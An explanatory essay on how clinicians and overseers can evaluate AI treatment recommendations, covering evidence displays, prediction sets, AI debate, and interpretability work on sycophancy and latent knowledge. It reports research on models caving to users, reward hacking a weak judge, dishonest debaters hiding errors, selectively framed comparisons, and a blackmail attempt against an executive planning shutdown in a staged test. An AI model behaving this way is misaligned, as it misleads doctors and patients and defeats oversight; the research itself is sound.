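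She can't skip this step by asking for the weight of evidence for "radiotherapy is the best option for him". To calculate it, the program would need data on past patients whose best treatment is known, and hospital records don't show which treatment was best for each patient.

### What happened when people saw evidence instead of advice

Le and colleagues tested the idea on house prices. In their first experiment, 302 people looked at 12 houses and judged how likely each was to have sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was right about six houses and wrong about the other six. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it referred to. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation.

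| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence with the answer hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time taken | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The Brier score penalises people for being confident and wrong. The group that saw evidence for all three prices scored significantly better on it than both other groups, and took no longer. Its over-reliance was 20.6 percentage points lower than that of the group that saw a recommendation, but its under-reliance, meaning rejection of correct advice, was 6.6 points higher.

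Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment it was right half the time, so there were many errors to catch. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 80% of the time, hiding its recommendation would lose 0.8 × 6.6 = 5.3 correct decisions per 100 and gain at most 0.2 × 20.6 = 4.1. The gain may be smaller, because someone who avoids one wrong price can pick another. On these figures, the evidence display leads to fewer correct decisions than showing the recommendation once the model is right more than about 76% of the time. People might follow the evidence more closely, though, if it came from a better model.

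In the second experiment, 95 new participants judged the same houses and explained each choice in writing. Those who saw evidence for every price cited the evidence more often than the other groups for all but two houses. They also noticed when two prices had similar support, which people with a single recommendation could not see.

But the evidence could also mislead them. For one house, all the evidence shown for "medium" was positive, and the evidence against "high" was strong. Everyone in the group chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence, although nobody meant to deceive. The model was wrong, and its evidence supported the same wrong answer.

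*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working web application that applies the idea to skin lesions. The user uploads an image, chooses one of seven diagnoses and sees which features of the image support it. The researchers checked that the underlying models classify images about as well as the standard models they are based on, but didn't test whether the tool helps doctors. In one version, the features are labelled only by number, such as "Feature 3", and illustrated with similar images. A dermatologist may struggle to judge whether an unnamed feature should count against melanoma.

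### Lists that grow with uncertainty

A program can also show alternatives without arguing for any of them. A *prediction set* is a list long enough to contain the right answer at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. The usual way to build one is *conformal prediction*, which works like this for a program that gives each diagnosis a probability:

1. Take 99 past patients whose diagnosis is now certain and whose records the program did not learn from.
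2. For each one, note the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Find the tenth-lowest of these 99 numbers. Say it is 15%.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the new patients resemble the old ones, the list will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even if the program's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the threshold comes from its results on real cases, though a poor program will produce longer lists. If the program gives a patient a 50% chance of melanoma, 30% of basal cell carcinoma and less than 15% of any other diagnosis, the list has two entries. If it gives a 96% chance of a harmless mole, the list has one. A single entry then shows that no other diagnosis met the threshold, which a bare recommendation doesn't show.

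Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists in a randomised trial registered in advance. People who received them were more accurate than people who received fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. Both of these groups saw alternatives, so the comparison shows the benefit of letting the length vary with the uncertainty, but doesn't show how much better a list is than a single answer.

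The best way to use the list is also poorly defined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. If the doctor suspects a diagnosis that isn't on the list, she can't decide whether to drop it from the 90% guarantee alone. The guarantee is an average over patients, and she may have noticed something about this one that wasn't available to the program. The average can also hide poor results for some groups of patients. If nine in ten patients have common conditions and one in ten has a rare cancer, a program whose lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the first group but only 45% of the second still meets the 90% target.

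The same gap in the hospital's records limits the method for treatments, because the records don't show which option was best for each man. If the hospital instead used the treatments that doctors gave, the list would contain the approved option 90% of the time, but nobody has measured how often it would contain the best one.

### Two models on opposite sides

All the evidence so far has come from one system, but in *debate* a second system attacks the first one's answer. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, describes debate as a game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides who wins. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

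An example shows why that might be so. Suppose two models disagree about what a hospital spent on 1,024 patients, and the judge has time to look up only one bill. The first model splits its total into one figure for patients 1 to 512 and one for the rest. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and the second model picks it. The first model then splits that figure in the same way. After ten rounds, they are arguing about a single patient, and the judge looks up that patient's bill. The opponent needs to find only one false part of a total that a liar has to defend in full.

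When no one argues the other side, people don't reliably notice false arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well language models persuaded people of true and false claims. False claims persuaded people as well as true ones did, except when people were already confident of the truth. That exception protects few of those who need advice, since people mostly ask about things they are unsure of. Even when participants were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong.

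Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person who discusses a question with a single model is in the same position as this judge. But in most experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes everything it says is therefore right only half the time, which makes consultancy easy for debate to beat.

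### The first results

The early successes came from reading tests in which only the debaters could see the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Comparing human and AI debaters suggested that greater skill helps judges in a debate and harms them in a consultancy. Judges in the human consultancies made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of test and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

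These judges lacked the text, so the debaters could help just by quoting it. The doctor already has the patient's file and needs help judging it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks, including mathematics and logic problems where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The judges were weaker language models standing in for people. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

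They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a real program gives advice. The judge was equally convinced by right and wrong answers. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer in a debate, the judge caught many more wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer right ones. An opponent that always objects will sometimes lead people away from good advice, much as hiding the recommendation did in the house-price experiment.

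### Debate with judges who already have an opinion

The doctor who leans towards radiotherapy is not a neutral judge. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones, and had them judge factual claims about the disease. Each person recorded a verdict, discussed the claim with either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then gave a final verdict. The share of correct verdicts changed as follows:

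| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Its ten-point lead over consultancy came mostly from the mainstream group, whom the consultant often talked out of correct answers. Among sceptics, the lead was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

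The consultant was wrong about half the time, though, and the researchers' session counts allow a fairer comparison. People ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If they reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right in about 79% of sessions, compared with 70% with debate. The two methods would do equally well if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. So for claims like these, debate looks most useful when the single adviser is unreliable or its reliability is unknown.

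In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

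The improvement is limited evidence that the debate helped. The judges were choosing between two statements, so their accuracy would also have risen from 41% to about 50% if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The two methods ended nine points apart, but with around 100 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy.

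AI judges gained less from debate. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. A hospital that used a weaker model to judge debates to save its doctors' time could therefore end up with worse decisions.

### What a useful critic needs

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a setup in which no model was made to lie. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline omitted the critic. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference for the other two. Where it helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer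 of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as it did without the critic.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. A critic can point to a specific input that makes a program fail, and the judge can try it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique. The doctor might use a second program that reads the first one's recommendation and prints the most serious objection, such as "He has an inflammatory bowel disease, which makes radiation riskier". She can check that in his file in a minute.

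Weak judges may do better if the models cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. This beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge, but debate was better by about 3% with stronger judges. These figures come from a single pair of models.

Developers can also use debate during training to try to stop a model from learning to please its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only source of reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The best accuracy was only slightly higher, 74.7% compared with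 72.6%, but it lasted, which matters when developers have no known answers they can use to decide when to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they sometimes cut a useful objection short.

### Where debate breaks down

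The hospital bills example worked because every false total contains a false part that the judge can look up. Many questions can't be split into parts that are so easy to check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists choosing a restaurant and choosing an immigration policy among debates where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. Choosing between radiotherapy and monitoring is partly like this, because no single fact in the file settles it.

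A mistake can be hard to find even in an argument made of small steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes *obfuscated arguments*, which a dishonest debater builds so that the opponent can only guess where the error is. Suppose a model combines 200 small adjustments into a survival estimate, and the honest opponent can tell that the total is too high but not which adjustments are wrong. One debater then gives the judge a detailed calculation, while the other can say only that it must be wrong somewhere.

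### When the system chooses what to compare

All of these methods share a weakness if the system itself selects the options and the evidence, because it can make its favourite look best without printing anything false. Suppose the true ten-year survival rates for this man are 90% with radiotherapy, 89% with monitoring and 78% with surgery. A program that favours radiotherapy has several ways to win the doctor over:

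- It can show only surgery as the alternative, so that radiotherapy appears to lead by 12 points.
- It can answer "Why radiotherapy and not surgery?" in detail and never raise monitoring.
- It can show all three treatments but compare them only on survival, leaving out the side effects that monitoring would avoid.

It can do the same with evidence. In the weight-of-evidence table, the chance of an aggressive tumour is 38% given all three findings. If the program showed only the high marker, the doctor would calculate 75%. Every number on her screen would be correct, so she would find no errors if she checked them against the hospital's records.

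The program can learn to do this without anyone designing it to. If a developer trains it on ratings of complete displays, and raters prefer displays that make the choice look clear, training will favour weak alternatives and one-sided evidence. The doctor might trust such a display more than a bare recommendation because it looks like a fair comparison.

An opposing model helps only if it has a reason to mention what the other model leaves out. If two models debate radiotherapy against surgery, neither gains by pointing out that monitoring may be better than both. Honest debaters can also steer the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that they may still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

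The most direct remedy is to stop the program from choosing which options to show. The hospital could fix the list for each condition in advance, so that every man with a tumour like this one sees surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, with the same outcomes in the same order. The program would fill in the figures but couldn't leave out an option. This works for common conditions, where guidelines name the reasonable treatments, but not for the drug combinations mentioned earlier, because there are thousands of them. A fixed list may also include treatments that don't suit a particular patient. Developers made the same complaint about the FDA's earlier rule.

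Evaluative AI leaves the choice to the doctor, who can ask about any treatment she thinks of but won't ask about one she has forgotten. It would help if the program also listed options. The doctor would write down her own first, so that the program's selection doesn't narrow hers.

### A second source of options

The hospital could also buy a second program to suggest options that the first one missed. How much this helps depends on whether both programs miss the same ones. Suppose each program leaves the best option off its list for 20% of patients. In the "shared gap" column, half of those omissions come from a guideline that all the programs learned from, and the rest are independent.

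| Number of programs | All miss the best option, independent omissions | All miss the best option, shared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

If the programs all share the same gap, a third one is hardly worth buying. Adding more programs can't bring the figure below 10%, and their agreement would make the doctor more confident in an incomplete list. Agreement between dependent sources tends to have this effect.

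Debate has the same limitation, because the two sides are often copies of one model, as they were in Carro and colleagues' experiments. If the model has never learned that monitoring suits men like this one, neither copy will bring it up.

Carro and colleagues also found some direct evidence that variety matters. They put AI judges with different starting beliefs into panels of seven and let them discuss the debate they had just read. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In panels drawn from five different models, they gave up a correct answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%). Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the uniform panels' accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. The mixed panels also differed in the personal backgrounds the researchers had assigned to the judges,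 so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

Models from different companies may still have learned from the same guidelines and journals, so a hospital shouldn't assume that their omissions are independent. It could check by asking specialists to review 200 past cases and note each time a program left out a reasonable treatment. The specialists wouldn't need to know which treatment was best. If each program missed a reasonable treatment in 40 cases, independent programs would both miss it in about eight. If both missed it in closer to 20, the second program would be adding much less than a buyer would expect for the price.

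## Inspecting the model's internals

The specialists' review would show which treatments the two programs leave out, but not why both print "Radiotherapy". To find out why, a researcher can look inside the model. A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which calculates a long list of numbers called *activations*. Any information the model used to choose its answer must have passed through these numbers. If the researcher could find the activations that track the man's survival and those that track the doctor's opinion, she could test which determined the recommendation.

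A hospital that uses a program over the internet usually sees only its output, so this work is done by developers and by academics who study models that anyone can download.

### Finding a direction and changing it

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, a formula that predicts something about the model's behaviour from its activations. To detect when a model gives in to a user who is wrong, a researcher would work like this:

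1. She asks the model many questions with known answers, and challenges the answers it gets right.
2. She records the activations at one layer during each conversation.
3. She labels a conversation 1 if the model switched to a wrong answer and 0 if it kept the right one.
4. She fits a weight for each activation, so that the formula gives high values for the 1s and low values for the 0s.
5. She tests the formula on new conversations.

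The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. To get w·h, she multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and b were −1. The sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be 82%. The weights also define a *direction*, because shifting the activations in proportion to them raises p as fast as possible.

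In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) built such probes for two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using 817 factual questions. The best probe for Gemma classified 99.6% of the conversations correctly.

That figure doesn't show that the model used what the probe detected. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a signal the model doesn't use to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test whether the model uses the signal, the researcher changes the activations along the direction, which is called *steering*, and checks how the answer changes. In the example, shifting the two activations by two units against the direction would lower p from 82% to 16%. That drop follows automatically from changing the probe's inputs, so the researcher has to check whether the model also stops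 giving in.

Genadi and colleagues steered three parts of each model: the attention heads, which move information between words; the MLP layers, which process each word separately; and the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. The table shows how often the models abandoned a right answer when challenged.

| Change to the model | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
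| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe's direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe's direction, MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe's direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering Gemma's residual stream made no difference, even though the 99.6% probe was trained there. In Llama, steering the residual stream or the MLP layers worked no better than a random push to the attention heads. Steering clearly helped only in Llama, when it pushed the attention heads in the probe's direction. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean Gemma went from reversing 35 of 86 right answers to reversing 31 of 90. That improvement could easily be chance.

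### The truth and the user's opinion

Genadi and colleagues also compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful" direction that earlier researchers had used to make models more accurate. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction improved its accuracy before and after the challenge, but it reversed its answers just as often. Steering against the sycophancy direction reduced the reversals without lowering accuracy. The average similarity between the two directions was −0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. At least in this small model, answering correctly and keeping a correct answer when challenged seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms.

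A probe for one kind of sycophancy may miss another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in to the user on facts with giving in on opinions, where a model that had stayed neutral adopts the user's view. They trained probes on one kind and tested them on both. The scores below give the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen sycophantic reply above a randomly chosen firm one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

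| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Gemma's probes transferred well, while Llama's factual probe did little better than guessing when applied to opinions. Steering showed the same difference. Steering with two separate directions reduced Llama's sycophancy to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined direction.

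This matters for the doctor's program because choosing between radiotherapy and monitoring is partly a question of fact and partly one of judgement. A developer couldn't assume that a probe trained on trivia would work on treatments. Her probe might also have a harder task than the ones in the study. Baez and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each reply, after the model had already agreed or refused, so their probes may partly have detected the wording of the reply. The researchers matched the replies for length and topic, but accept that other irrelevant differences probably remained.

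*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looks at an earlier stage, while a model is still writing out its reasoning. At the end of each sentence, the researchers used the activations to predict

log [ P(correct answer) / P(user's wrong answer) ].

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and the user's answer 20%, this number is 1.1. If the two probabilities swap, it is −1.1. A developer could therefore see a model shift towards the user's answer as it happens, rather than only afterwards. Guessing from whether a sentence contained the word "user" was right 50–56% of the time, so vocabulary alone does not explain the result. The researchers suspect that in Falcon, one of the four models, sycophancy either depends mainly on particular words or arises in parts they did not probe.

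A developer could train two probes on the model's internals, one for its estimate of which treatment gives the longest survival and one for its estimate of which treatment the doctor favours. She could then steer the model along each probe's direction in turn. If the recommendation changed only when she altered the estimate of the doctor's opinion, the model would be recommending the treatment it predicts the doctor favours, whether or not it predicts that treatment gives the longest survival.

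She could easily train the second probe by writing different opinions into the doctor's notes. To train the first, she would need cases where somebody knows the best treatment. The researchers in the experiments above avoided this difficulty because they had an answer key and the user was wrong. They could therefore separate one user's opinion from the answer key, but if the key is what experts believe, this method can't separate the experts' belief from the truth.

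### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out this problem. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with a camera, and the model's activations might then contain that fact even though the picture looked normal. The title refers to getting a model to report such facts.

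In ARC's standard example, a camera films a diamond on a pedestal. The obvious approach is to train a second program, the *reporter*, to read the model's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using answers that people supply in cases they can judge. But two very different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the activations contain, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person looking at the camera image would believe and gives that as its answer.

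The doctor's program could have the same problem. Suppose a reporter answers the question "Is this tumour aggressive?" and the model can detect a faint pattern in the scans that no specialist can see.

| What specialists can see | Actual tumour | Specialists' label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy clearly aggressive | Aggressive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biopsy clearly slow-growing | Slow-growing | No | No | No |
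| Rapid growth between scans | Aggressive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looks aggressive, but the faint pattern shows it isn't | Slow-growing | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters match all three labels. Another thousand labelled cases wouldn't separate them, because specialists label only what they can judge, and in those cases what they believe is true. If they did label the fourth case, they would write "Yes", and training would then favour the human simulator. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that even training on error-free labels doesn't favour a model that tells the truth over one that tells people what they believe. Which reporter the developer gets then depends on something else, such as which is simpler or faster to run.

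Even if a linear probe is too simple to compute what a specialist would believe, it could read this from a language model trained on medical text, because the model probably already represents specialists' beliefs.

### Proposed remedies

Early the following year, ARC offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. A proposal could win by surviving every counterexample that ARC had already listed, even if ARC then thought of a new one. The main ideas and ARC's objections were:

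| Remedy | Why it might work | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the model's activations | A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the pictures are the same | The reporter can use the activations as random numbers and pick any story that fits the picture |
| Reward answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the activations | True answers carry useful information | The reporter can hide a code in its wording, or in answers that people can't check |
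| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | As tampering gets faster, a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" | The model's own representation may be abrupt, as when adding the word "not" reverses a sentence |
| Limit which activations the reporter can read | A human simulator needs the picture, while the truth lies in earlier steps of the calculation | Predicting what people believe sometimes takes fewer activations |
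| Compress the activations first | Compression may discard what a human simulator needs | The best compression may itself work by predicting people's beliefs |
| Edit the activations until one answer changes, then check whether the other answers still make sense | Editing a real fact should have sensible consequences | The reporter can detect the edit and invent consequences that people would find plausible |
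| Start with a simple model and update the reporter as the model grows | An honest reporter may need only small changes to stay honest | A larger model may start predicting in an entirely new way, which is harder to translate |

The editing proposal resembles the causal test for sycophancy, but in the sycophancy experiments the researchers compared the model's answers with an answer key. Under the editing proposal, the researcher instead judges success by whether the reporter's other answers look plausible to people, and a human simulator can produce answers that do.

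Other entrants suggested training several reporters and keeping those that agree. ARC replied that this helps only if some of them are already honest, and that human simulators may agree with one another more readily than honest reporters do.

These objections describe the worst case. ARC rejects a method if it can imagine a plausible model that defeats it, and most of its counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the activations. For the compression method, ARC concedes that the counterexample may take too much computing to be feasible. A real reporter might therefore be honest, but the developer couldn't confirm that from the labelled cases.

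### Reading words from the activations

A newer method needs no labelled examples of truth or sycophancy. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

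which measures how a small change in that layer's activations h affects the activations at the last layer. They averaged over a thousand texts, so that J reflects the model's general tendencies and not one context. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

When Anthropic's Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens before Claude answers "8". Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6", so the pattern was part of the calculation and not just a by-product of it.

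The lens also showed assessments that Claude never wrote down. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to shut the model down was having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model replied, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the patterns for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. If a hospital staged a test for sycophancy, a model might likewise behave better in the test than in ordinary use with doctors.

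The result closest to the doctor's question comes from a model that researchers deliberately trained to appease the biases of reward models. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". If the lens showed "approval" as the doctor's program chose radiotherapy, and removing that pattern changed the recommendation, that would be strong evidence that the program was trying to please someone.

The absence of such a word should not reassure the doctor. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour may bypass the patterns it reads. In one test, they replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when it only had to continue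 the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Years of ratings that slightly favour radiotherapy could make recommending it as automatic as continuing that passage. The lens also shows what the model is disposed to say, which may be what specialists believe.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers used the probes to look for things they could already name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people might not have had. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human examples or ratings, so it was not trained to favour moves that people would approve of.

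Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the line it preferred, z⁺, with those along worse lines it had considered, z⁻. They looked for a direction v that satisfied

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, while keeping the sum of the sizes of its weights as small as possible. Such a direction might represent an idea behind the plan, such as restricting the opponent's pieces. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the easy ideas would be common to both.

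The researchers tried to teach each direction to an earlier version of AlphaZero through example positions, and this test eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than patterns from human games did. They also ran a causal test on familiar chess themes, using puzzles with known solutions. Strengthening a theme's direction made AlphaZero solve more of that theme's puzzles.

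Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to learn the new concepts. Each first attempted puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
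| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the fourth player's improvement was a single puzzle. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is probably more than luck, but the later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group of grandmasters attempted both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves.

The grandmasters' comments show how they came to see merit in moves they had not chosen. In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to e3. The detour took an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakened the protection around Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever".

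Not every lesson worked. One player found AlphaZero's move in a first-stage puzzle about sacrificing a pawn to gain space, then rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar principles more.

The study shows that experts can learn from a system whose choices they would initially reject. But a clever argument can also persuade grandmasters, and a higher score means only that they agreed with AlphaZero more often. By itself, that is the same kind of evidence as Watson's concordance rates. It is stronger evidence here because chess has an independent measure of a good move. The rules decide who wins, whatever anyone thinks of the moves, and thousands of games can show which of two players is stronger. A sceptical grandmaster could also play out a disputed position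 against a strong program.

A hospital could run the same three stages with doctors and a treatment program. After studying the program's recommendations, the doctors would probably make choices closer to its own. But this would happen even if the program had only learned what earlier doctors approved of, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done over the next ten years on the other treatment.
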